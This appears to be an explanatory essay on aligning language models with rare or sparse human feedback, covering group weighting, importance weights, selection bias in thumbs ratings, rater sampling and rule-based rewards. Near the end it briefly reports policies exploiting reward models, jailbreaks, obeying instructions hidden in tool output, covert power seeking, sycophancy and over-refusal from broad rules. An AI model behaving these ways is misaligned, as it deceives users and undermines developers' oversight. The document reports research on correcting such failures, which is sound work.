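But a high loss does not always mean that the model behaves badly. If raters split three to one on every pair, no model can bring the average loss below 0.56. If they split 19 to one, the minimum is 0.20. Even clinicians often disagreed about ChatGPT's mental-health answers, so a group of such cases could still have the highest loss after the model had learned all it could from the labels. Training would then keep giving half the weight to that group. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from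 Human Feedback* (2026) also argues that worst-case value is not always the right benchmark, and uses regret instead, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Applying regret to groups would mean subtracting each group's unavoidable loss, such as the 0.56 for a three-to-one split, before comparing them.

The training procedure of Ramesh and colleagues is also awkward for very small groups. At each step it draws a group in proportion to its size, takes one preference pair from it and divides that pair's loss by the group's share of the data. It uses the result to raise the group's weight, then updates the policy, again dividing by the share. A group with 1% of the pairs gets one update in every 100 steps on average, scaled up 100 times. For a group with one pair in 100,000, the update would be scaled up 100,000 times, and that single pair could disrupt the whole model.

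The procedure also needs a group label for every pair, which it adds to the prompt. This works for rare prompts, since a classifier can recognise a message from someone in crisis, but not for rare outputs, because nobody can tell in advance which everyday questions the model will answer with an obscenity.

### Evidence for group weights

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the pure worst-group method on artificial data with two groups and 300 preference pairs. It gave the worse-off group a lower loss than ordinary training did. Its advantage over fixed importance weights was small when the groups differed only in size, but much larger when they also differed in how easy their preferences were to learn.

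They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to match survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust method improved results for the worst group and narrowed the gap between countries. Even the smallest group, China, supplied 12% of the data, so the experiment did not test rare cases. The procedure put more weight on the second and fifth groups, which the model had handled poorly from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, the fifth was Japan, which supplied the most data. The result supports giving weight to difficult groups, which need not be rare. The survey questions asked for opinions, so a low score meant a poor match with a country's views, not a dangerous answer.

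Later work has extended the idea. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the fixed list of groups and trains against the worst case among many preference distributions close to the training data. *TPO* (2026) proposes a three-level version, partly to reduce disparities for underrepresented groups, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group weighting to reasoning tasks. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) leaves the sample weights unchanged and instead scores each response against the reward standards of its own preference group, so that a majority with different standards does not distort the comparison.

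The position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) suggests that reward models get too little training signal on rare preferences and develop blind spots, which the policy then learns to exploit. The proposed remedy includes an extra loss on rare cases, with a weight that starts near zero and rises during training so that these cases do not overwhelm the model early on. Liu reports no experiments, but the paper's theoretical bound on errors in rare cases suggests a limit to what extra weight can do. One term in the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, so four times as many examples would halve it, while a larger weight on the same examples would leave it unchanged.

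### What extra weight costs

Statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 rare examples in a set of 1,000 carry half the total weight. Each has 5% of the total, and each of the other 990 has about 0.05%. The formula gives 39.6, so the set is worth about 40 equally weighted examples. One wrong label among the ten controls 5% of the training signal, 99 times as much as a wrong label on an ordinary example. Smaller weights cost far less:

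| Share of total weight on the 10 rare examples | Weight of each, relative to an ordinary example | Effective sample size | Share held by one wrong rare label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 11 | 550 | 1% |
| 25% | 33 | 147 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 99 | 40 | 5% |

Giving rare examples eleven times the weight keeps more than half the sample's precision. The last step in the table, which raises their share of the total weight from 25% to 50%, only doubles their influence but removes almost three-quarters of the remaining precision.

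The figure of 40 overstates the loss in one respect. It describes a single average over all the examples, but a large model can learn different answers for different prompts. The 990 ordinary examples still teach it how to answer ordinary prompts. The loss of precision matters more for whatever the two kinds of prompt share, such as a general tendency to refuse, because the ten rare examples can now shift that tendency as much as the other 990.

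Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 65%. If the chance is 25%, as it may be on difficult cases, two or three of the ten will probably be wrong. But checking ten labels takes little work. Using the majority label from nine independent graders, as in the earlier example, would require 90 judgements and cut the expected number of wrong labels from 2.5 to 0.5. A developer should therefore collect those judgements before giving the examples half the weight.

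### Why the effect can fade

Even correct weights may have little effect after long training. Byrd and Lipton trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 images, and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (complete passes through the data), the effect had almost disappeared. On a typical test image, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which tend to raise agreement, but the weights still had little effect by then.

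The reason is that a network able to fit every example never has to sacrifice one for another. The usual classification loss also falls roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model gets an example right. A weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so it has the same effect as a fixed handicap of $\ln w$ on the margin. For a weight of 256, the handicap is about 5.5. This is large when margins are around 2, but training keeps pushing the margins up, and the handicap matters less and less. DPO's loss has the same shape, so weights on preference pairs should fade in the same way if training goes on long enough and the model can fit every pair.

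L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored part of the effect of weighting because it limits how far margins can grow. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the L2 remedy unsatisfying because a weight's effect then depends on a setting unrelated to the importance of the examples. Discarding examples from one class had a lasting effect. A developer with millions of ordinary examples could therefore leave some out to raise the share of rare ones.

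Theoretical work has since explained much of this. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that for simple linear models able to separate the two classes, weights change the speed of training but not the final boundary. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, including the kind of group weighting that Ramesh and colleagues use. Their proofs cover linear models and very wide neural networks trained on a squared loss. They also found that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the model's fit to its training data.

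Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential shape of the standard loss. They replaced it with one that falls more slowly, as $1/m^\alpha$, where $m$ is the margin. A weight then multiplies the margin instead of adding a fixed amount to it, so it still matters when margins are large. In image tests, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with the weighted standard loss. Their theory for $\alpha = 1$ also calls for much larger weights than usual. If one class has ten times as many examples, the best weight for the smaller class is around 1,000 instead of the usual 10, which would be reckless to apply to ten noisy complaints.

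*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, found that the effect of weighting on cat and dog images was gone after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect when the classes were the same size. When one class was much rarer, the case most like rare feedback, neither weights alone nor weights with L2 corrected the network's bias towards the common class. Vo also tested weights on a change in the mix of animals and vehicles, but those models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence about weighting.

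The effect of the weights does not fade, however, when two raters label the same preference pair in opposite ways, because no model can satisfy both. Suppose three raters prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other. Tripling the fourth rater's weight turns the result into a tie, however long training continues. Weights therefore have their most lasting effect where raters disagree, which makes checking the labels even more important.

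### Language models trained for a few passes

Most of the evidence for fading comes from small image classifiers trained for hundreds of passes over the data, while developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights the results took over 100 passes to settle. The theory also suggests that fading can be slow. Xu and colleagues' bound on the distance from the final boundary shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving it can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million.

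A weight that changes only the speed of learning can be very useful when training is short, because training might otherwise stop before the model has learned much from the rare examples. But the extra speed also makes memorisation more likely. At a weight of 99, three passes initially push the model towards a rare example about as hard as 297 ordinary passes would. The model may memorise those ten answers and still handle similar prompts badly.

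Developers can repeat rare examples instead of giving them extra weight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Upsample or Upweight?*, using training data in which some languages were much rarer than others. The methods are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset, but in practice each update uses a small batch. A heavily weighted example then causes an occasional very large update, while repeated copies spread the same total effect over many batches. They found that repetition made training steadier and faster but increased the risk of overfitting. They recommend repeating rare languages heavily at first and less later, which is the opposite of Liu's schedule for rare preferences.

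*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, is a large practical example. It sampled each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to a power between 0 and 1. Lower powers favour rare languages, and error rates on those languages fell as the power was reduced. The final system used powers of 0.5 for data sources and 0.25 for languages, as a compromise between rare languages and performance across all the sources. For two groups with 99% and 1% of the data, a power of 0.5 would raise the smaller group's share to about 9%, and 0.25 would raise it to about 24%, compared with 50% under equal weighting.

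*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that repeating selected examples during fine-tuning made language models more accurate on several mathematics tests. Weights can therefore still have an effect in language models as they are normally trained. But neither study shows that weights would fix a rare failure known from a few disputed judgements, because mathematics problems have answers that anyone can check, and even a rare language usually supplies far more than ten examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

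Extra weight can be combined with the label smoothing described earlier, which keeps the model from becoming too certain of a single judgement. With an ordinary DPO loss and a weight of 99, a rare pair pushes the policy harder than a new ordinary pair would until its margin reaches about 5.3, which corresponds to more than 99% confidence in the label. Smoothing for a 10% error rate caps the margin at 2.2 whatever the pair's weight, and the extra weight brings the model to that cap sooner.

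In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a weight on a rare prompt cancels out of the exact solution, just as the prompt's frequency does. The size of the reward does affect that solution. Doubling the score gap between a good response and a bad one changes their odds as much as halving $\beta$ would, but only on that prompt. A developer who wants severity to shape the final model should therefore put it into the reward, and use weights to ensure the model learns from the rare prompts before training ends. However, if a good answer is mistakenly judged to be bad, the larger penalty suppresses it just as strongly.

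## The case for correcting the sample of people and cases first

Damping and extra weight both change how strongly a model reacts to the feedback a developer already has. Supporters of a third view want the developer to first find out where that feedback came from. If dissatisfied users rate far more often than satisfied ones, or if most raters come from a few groups of people, the average judgement reflects the people who responded, who may differ greatly from the people who use the model. Shrinkage makes such an average steadier without making it more accurate, and giving complaints extra weight makes an overrepresented group count for even more.

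### One set of ratings, many possible systems

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 90% are good. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and every rating is correct. The developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 47% of the ratings are positive. The usual 95% confidence interval for 190 ratings runs from about 40% to 54%, so chance does not explain the gap from the true 90%. Shrinkage barely changes the estimate. If the average of similar cases counts as much as 20 ratings, as in the earlier example, the estimate moves only 10% of the way towards that average.

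Inverse-probability weighting corrects this kind of selection bias. It counts each rating as one divided by the chance that such an answer gets rated. A thumbs-up had a 1% chance of arriving, so it stands for 100 good answers, and a thumbs-down stands for 10 bad ones:

$$\frac{90 \times 100}{90 \times 100 + 100 \times 10} = \frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000} = 90\%$$

This is the original use of importance weights. But the developer has to know the two response rates, which can't be worked out from the ratings alone. A model that gave good answers only half the time would get the same 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down if users rated 1.8% of its 5,000 good answers and 2% of its 5,000 bad ones.

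More generally, let $q$ be the share of good answers and let $\kappa$ be the number of times more often users rate a bad answer than a good one. With $u$ thumbs-up and $d$ thumbs-down,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \kappa\,\frac{u}{d}$$

Every value of $\kappa$ gives a different model that fits the counts perfectly:

| Bad answers rated this many times as often ($\kappa$) | Share of good answers rated | Share of bad answers rated | Implied share of good answers |
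|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 1.1 | 1.8% | 2% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The raw average amounts to assuming the first row. A developer who wants a better estimate needs some outside information about $\kappa$.

### A correction tested on simulated thumbs

Two engineers at the networking company Cisco, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much outside information is enough. Their method has three steps. It first groups conversations by topic, using an algorithm that places texts with similar meanings together. It then estimates each topic's share of good answers with the shrinkage described earlier, which statisticians also call partial pooling. Finally, it averages the topics according to their true shares of traffic, a step called poststratification:

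$$\bar{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c\, q_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is topic $c$'s share of all conversations, which the developer can count without ratings, and $q_c$ is its share of good answers.

Poststratification works well when the bias comes from differences between topics. Suppose 80% of conversations are about coding, where 95% of answers are good and users rate one in 200. The other 20% are about health, where 70% of answers are good and users rate one in 25. From 10,000 conversations, the developer receives 40 ratings on coding and 80 on health, and 78% of all the ratings are positive. Weighting the topics by traffic gives $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$, which is the true share of good answers. Weighting cannot correct the bias if dissatisfied users rate more often within each topic, because the ratings would then understate the share of good answers in each one.

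To measure both kinds of bias, Morandi and Viswanathan needed data in which they knew the right answer. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four model answers scored by GPT-4. They sampled 5,000 prompts and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% of the answers did. They then hid the scores and simulated users. They gave each topic its own rating rate for good answers, between 2% and 12%, and a value of $\kappa$ between 1 and a maximum that they varied from 1 to 30.

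They compared several versions of the statistical model. The simplest assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users of a topic respond equally often. Another let the two response rates differ in each topic but assumed very little about them. The informed version added two rough expectations, or priors: that users rate about 7% of good answers, and that they rate bad ones about 2.5 times as often. All versions had the same uninformative prior on quality itself. The errors, in percentage points, were:

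| Highest $\kappa$ in the simulation | Raw share of thumbs-up | Topic weights, equal response rates | Separate response rates, weak priors | Separate response rates, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed version was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. According to the paper's abstract, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points over the same range, but in the full results its error was only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often. In that case the informed version did worse than no correction at all, because it assumed a bias that did not exist. It did better than the raw average once dissatisfied users rated up to three times as often as satisfied ones, and its advantage grew as that maximum rose. The abstract's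 error of 22 to 33 points for the versions without informed priors is accurate for a maximum $\kappa$ of 10.

Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the failures to having more unknowns than data. For each topic, the statistical model has to estimate three quantities, the share of good answers and the two response rates, from two useful numbers: how many conversations received a rating and how many of those ratings were positive. Making the model more elaborate doesn't add data. The simplest version was also badly overconfident. In 50 repeated simulations, its 95% intervals were typically 6 points wide and never contained the true value. The informed version's intervals contained it every time, but they were about 40 points wide. A developer may be able to tell from such an interval that the raw figure is too low, but not whether last month's update made the AI model better or worse.

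### Where the expectations come from

The test conditions favoured the informed version. The simulator drew rating rates for good answers from a range centred on 7%, the same value as the prior. With a maximum $\kappa$ of 10, the typical simulated $\kappa$ was about 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5, and simulated users rated about 17% of answers, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan give for real products. Every simulated rating was also accurate. In real use, the Claude conversations with the most potential to mislead users received more thumbs-up than average, and no adjustment for response rates would correct that.

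In a real product, a developer would have to choose the priors from the feedback dashboard, which shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down as shares of all conversations. To turn these shares into response rates, the developer has to guess the model's quality, which is what they want to estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using 50% as a stand-in. They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to absorb the error for any quality between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. However, their introduction cites a deployed system with a corrected quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

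In the example of 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, this shortcut gives response rates of 1.8% and 2%, which centres the priors on the half-good model in the second row of the table. The true $\kappa$ of 10 is more than three and a half standard deviations away. The shortcut is least suitable for a model that rarely fails.

A small random check is much more informative. Suppose the developer picks 20 of the 10,000 answers at random and has someone grade them. If 90% of all the answers are good, at least 16 of the 20 will be good about 96% of the time. If only half are good, that will happen less than 1% of the time. The developer can distinguish these two cases with 20 random grades but not with the 190 volunteered ratings, because the developer chose which answers to grade and knows each one's chance of selection. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a small graded set as a check on their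 method.

Developers can also concentrate random grading on rare prompts. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, suppose a classifier finds the 1,000 that come from people in a delusional crisis, and clinicians grade a random 200 of them. If 20 answers are bad, each represents five, so the developer can estimate 100 bad answers in all. The developer set the sampling rate, so it doesn't have to guess the weight of five from users' habits. The same approach fails for rare outputs. If 200 random everyday answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150,000 conversations.

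### What happens to rare topics

Poststratification is also limited as a remedy for rare failures because it weights each topic by its share of traffic. Suppose a topic accounts for one conversation in 10,000 and the model's failure rate on it rises from 10% to 90%. The corrected estimate of overall quality falls by 0.008 percentage points, which is accurate as an average but too small to give the developer a reason to act.

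The topic might be left out of the calculation. Morandi and Viswanathan used a clustering algorithm that assigns no topic to texts in sparse regions, and they discarded those texts, 49% of their data. They also required each topic to have at least 80 prompts, or 1.6% of the sample. They defend the exclusion by arguing that a tiny group's estimate would mostly repeat the prior. That is reasonable when the goal is an overall average, but it removes the prompts on which a rare failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

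The method can also flag individual topics, which would be more useful here. By default, it flags a topic when the estimated share of good answers is below 70% and the 95% interval is less than 10 points wide. Without data from other topics, an interval that narrow takes roughly 320 ratings. If users rate 1% of conversations, the topic would need about 32,000 conversations before it could be flagged. The thresholds are only illustrative, but any rule that requires a narrow interval will miss the topics with the least data. For rare topics, it would make more sense to flag wide intervals that include a bad result, and to have people grade more conversations on those topics.

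A developer does not always need to correct the sample before acting. If one user reports that the model encouraged them to stop taking their medication, and a doctor confirms that the answer was dangerous, the finding holds however unusual the user is. Selection bias distorts estimates of how often failures happen and how they compare, but it is much less of a reason to doubt a confirmed failure. The case for correcting the sample first is therefore strongest when a developer is setting priorities or measuring progress, and weaker when it already has a verified failure to fix.

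### Choosing and weighting the raters

The people who judge the answers are also a sample. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe one of the largest attempts to broaden that sample. Their team at Meta built Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. An older public dataset of similar size had 115 raters and was entirely in English. Meta hired its raters through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, trained them and tested their attention. The team also selected 2,215 of these raters to form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country.

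Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative, reserving the word for a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov that also matched education and region. Even a perfect match on all five traits would miss unmeasured differences, such as people's reasons for signing up for labelling work. For rare cases, the most useful feature of Community Alignment may be that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. These repeated judgements let a developer see whether everyone mildly dislikes an unpopular answer or a few people strongly dislike it.

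Recruiting a broad range of raters does not help if the answers they compare do not differ in relevant ways. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and sorted the answers by the values they expressed. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In training experiments with simulated preferences, models learned the less common values far better from these varied sets than from ordinary ones. Likewise, raters cannot object to a failure if neither answer in the pair contains it.

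Developers who already have their data can weight the raters they have. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply poststratification to people instead of topics. The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose the population consists of equal numbers of type A and type B people, but six of a tweet's nine raters are type A and three are type B. The weights are

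$$w_A = \frac{1/2}{2/3} = 0.75, \qquad w_B = \frac{1/2}{1/3} = 1.5$$

A type B judgement should therefore count twice as much as a type A judgement, and PAIR does this by adding a second copy of every type B judgement to the training data. The data now contain twelve judgements, but still from only nine raters. By the formula for effective sample size given earlier, these twelve are equivalent to eight equally weighted judgements.

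Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 real tweets with simulated raters, in which type B people were more likely than type A people to call a tweet offensive. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict the labels. When there were too few type B raters, the model's predicted probabilities differed from the share of people who found each tweet offensive, and this error grew as the difference between the types increased. Copying the type B raters' judgements removed almost all of it. The model's yes-or-no decisions also became less accurate as the types grew further apart, but the loss of accuracy was about the same for every mix of raters. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would therefore have missed both the error in the probabilities and its correction.

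The benefit was much less clear for hate speech, which raters marked in 16.7% of cases. On the full set of tweets, the model trained on adjusted data did no better than those trained on unbalanced data. The results looked more promising on the 360 tweets that had divided the original raters most evenly. Eckman and colleagues suggest that the method had too few positive labels, and that their way of simulating raters made this problem worse. Hate speech in this dataset was more than a thousand times as common as a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and the method cannot supply missing positive examples because it only copies existing judgements.

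### When background predicts judgement

Eckman and colleagues note that weighting by a trait removes bias only if the trait is related to the judgements. In their simulation, the trait was the only cause of disagreement. Evidence from real data is mixed on whether traits and judgements are related. One reason for doubt is Raj's finding that background explained very little of how people use a rating scale.

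In a larger study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found small differences by gender and age. They asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who spreads lies, and collected about 23,000 choices. Women favoured the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Both favoured impulsive actions 42% of the time. The largest gap between the main age groups was six points, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic action somewhat more often than older people. But most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The figures are also averages over many dilemmas, so two groups could disagree about individual cases and still have the same average.

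Judgements of offensiveness depend more on background. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) analysed human ratings of Reddit comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average was 0.052 above the overall mean and White raters' was 0.018 below it, while men's and women's averages were almost identical. Weighting by race would therefore change the results a little, but weighting by gender would not. The paper also cites earlier work which found that a person's past ratings or stated values predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. Zhang and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, since people within each of the five countries differed widely in the values they preferred.

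When a failure is rare, the relevant trait in a rater may be one that no census records. A rater's ability to judge whether a reply to someone with psychosis is safe probably depends less on their age than on whether they have treated psychosis or lived with it. A panel that exactly matched the population would include few such people.

Sampling people in proportion to the population also lets the majority outvote small groups. If 5% of users find an answer seriously harmful and the rest slightly prefer it, a representative panel will favour it by 95% to 5%, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn to score it highly. The developer would have to analyse the smaller group separately to notice the harm.

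In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that adding more raters from a group is not enough to align models with it. They compared the judgements of four small language models with those of the raters of an offensiveness dataset. In most comparisons, the models were furthest from young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, although these men were the largest group in the rater pool, with 169 people. This suggests that a model can start out far from a group's views, perhaps because of the text it first learned from. However, the researchers had not trained the models on these ratings, so they did not test whether feedback from that group would bring a model closer.

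### Simulating the raters who are missing

A developer who lacks raters from some group may ask a judge model to rate as a member of that group would, by adding a line such as "you are a Black woman" to its instructions. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 openly available models, using 43,402 human ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of the group had given.

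Without any profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile helped most of the base models, which had learned only to predict text. Results were worse for the versions trained to follow instructions, which developers normally use as judges. When such a model was told to answer as a Black person, its offensiveness ratings moved further from Black raters' judgements, equivalent to shifting about 30% of them one step further away on the five-point scale. The profile of a Black woman widened the gap even more, and larger models were also affected.

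The models seem to have followed a stereotype. Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles improved the match on politeness for a reason unrelated to the groups. The models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

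If a developer invents ratings for a group missing from the sample, poststratification amplifies any stereotypes in them by weighting the ratings up to the group's share of the population. The invented ratings also hide the gap in the sample, so the developer has less reason to recruit real people. It is safer to keep the group's estimate close to the overall average and record it as highly uncertain until real ratings are available.

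A developer does not need a huge panel to recruit those raters. A random panel of 1,000 users would include about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of users, but a developer can recruit ten members of that group directly and give them a smaller weight in any overall average. Ten raters are enough to show that a group finds an answer far more harmful than other people do, but too few to detect a difference as small as the average one between Black raters and everyone else in the offensiveness data.

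## The case for written rules and model judges in place of case-by-case feedback

Even well-chosen raters can only object to failures they see, but a written rule can also cover cases that nobody has rated. In the earlier example, a doctor confirmed a user's complaint that the model had encouraged them to stop taking their medication. The developer could store this as one preference pair, or write a rule against advising people to stop prescribed medication without consulting a doctor. A judge model could then apply the rule to 100,000 answers about hundreds of drugs. People still have to write the rule and check that the judge applies it properly, but this work doesn't have to grow with the number of answers.

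Rules are also easier to inspect than labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of human preference labels. A list of ten principles is short enough for anyone to read, and a developer can change one without collecting a new set of labels.

### From a rule to a reward

Bai and colleagues' method, developed at Anthropic, has two stages. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticises its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of about ten, rewrites the answer, and repeats the process with other principles. The developers fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle.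 These choices replace human labels about harm. The developers combine them with human labels about helpfulness, train a reward model on the combined data, and use that reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels about harm. Bai and colleagues also tested how accurately language models could pick the better response in 438 pairs with known answers. Large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

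People supplied many of the harmful prompts as well as the principles. Crowdworkers had written these prompts while trying to bait earlier models into misbehaving. A model judge can apply a rule only to cases that someone has found or invented, so a developer still needs a source of rare prompts.

Later systems turned rules into scores more directly. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, describe two of them. For Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, researchers wrote rules, human raters marked violations, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. OpenAI's rule-based rewards split a safety policy into simple propositions about a response. For a message from someone in a delusional crisis, two such propositions might be that the reply suggests a source of help and that it endorses the delusion. A linear model combines them into a reward:

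$$r_{\text{rules}}(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Here $s_i$ is the grade for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight fitted to data. Endorsing a delusion could have a large negative weight, and suggesting help could have a smaller positive one.

Wang and Xiong's own method, AutoRule, uses a plain average instead. A judge model answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies each of $K$ rules, and the rule score is the share of yes answers. They multiply this score by 10, subtract a constant, and add the score from an ordinary reward model. With 25 rules, breaking any one of them lowers the reward by 0.4 points. An answer that encourages someone to stop their medication but follows every other rule would get a higher rule score than a safe answer that breaks two rules about tone. A developer worried about rare but severe failures would need unequal weights, or a rule that overrides the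 others.

### Learning the rules from examples

Writing good rules takes time and expertise, but AutoRule automates it. Wang and Xiong drew 256 random preference pairs from UltraFeedback, the public collection that Morandi and Viswanathan used to simulate thumbs ratings. They used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate step-by-step explanations of why the preferred response in each pair was better. The model then extracted general rules from these explanations and merged the duplicates, which typically cut the list to 1–2% of its original length.

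AutoRule trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with both the rules and a reward model fitted to a filtered set of about 33,000 pairs. In a standard test that adjusts for the length of answers, the trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best of four models trained without the rules. The model trained with the rules also kept its advantage during a second pass through the data, while some of the others got worse, apparently because they had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model.

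It is unclear how much of this gain came from the rules themselves. Wang and Xiong told the judge to answer yes only if a response was also concise. When they dropped this condition and stopped rescaling the rule reward, the win rate fell to 14.5%, below that of all four models trained without rules.

A random sample of 256 pairs is also unlikely to produce a rule about a rare failure. If one pair in 1,000 contains the failure, the sample has a 23% chance of including it. If one pair in 100,000 does, the chance is about 1 in 400. Many of the extracted rules concerned general qualities such as brevity, clarity and logical flow, although one recommended referring users to professionals where relevant. To get rules about rare failures, a developer would have to add known failures to the sample. Even then, one complaint about medication could lead to a narrow rule about stopping drugs or a broad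 rule against medical advice, and the broad rule could cause over-refusal.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses written criteria to address a different kind of scarcity, a shortage of excellent responses. It argues that policies learn to exploit a reward model mainly because the reward model cannot tell excellent responses from very good ones. A model seldom writes excellent responses before this training, so the reward model has few examples to learn from. Developers can get more from a stronger model or by rewriting existing answers, but a reward model trained directly on these may learn their incidental features, such as another model's style. The paper proposes comparing strong and varied responses, writing a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that captures what separates them, and using the rubric to score the policy's own answers. In the experiments, this substantially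 reduced exploitation of the reward.

The study concerns rare excellent responses, not rare failures. A similar approach to failures would use a rubric written from bad answers produced on purpose, which often differ from those a model gives unprompted. A rubric that described only the harm might still apply to failures that occur unprompted, but this extrapolates from the study's results.

### Ten failures and few training examples

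Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much automated grading can achieve without new human feedback. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, searched for ways to correct small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several public benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark was a fixed set of test cases graded automatically by a simple rule or a judge model.

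The ten failures were:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- seeking power by covert or harmful means
- stating something the model has indicated is false
- making claims that a source does not support
- letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes about them
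- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- hiding uncertainty

Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

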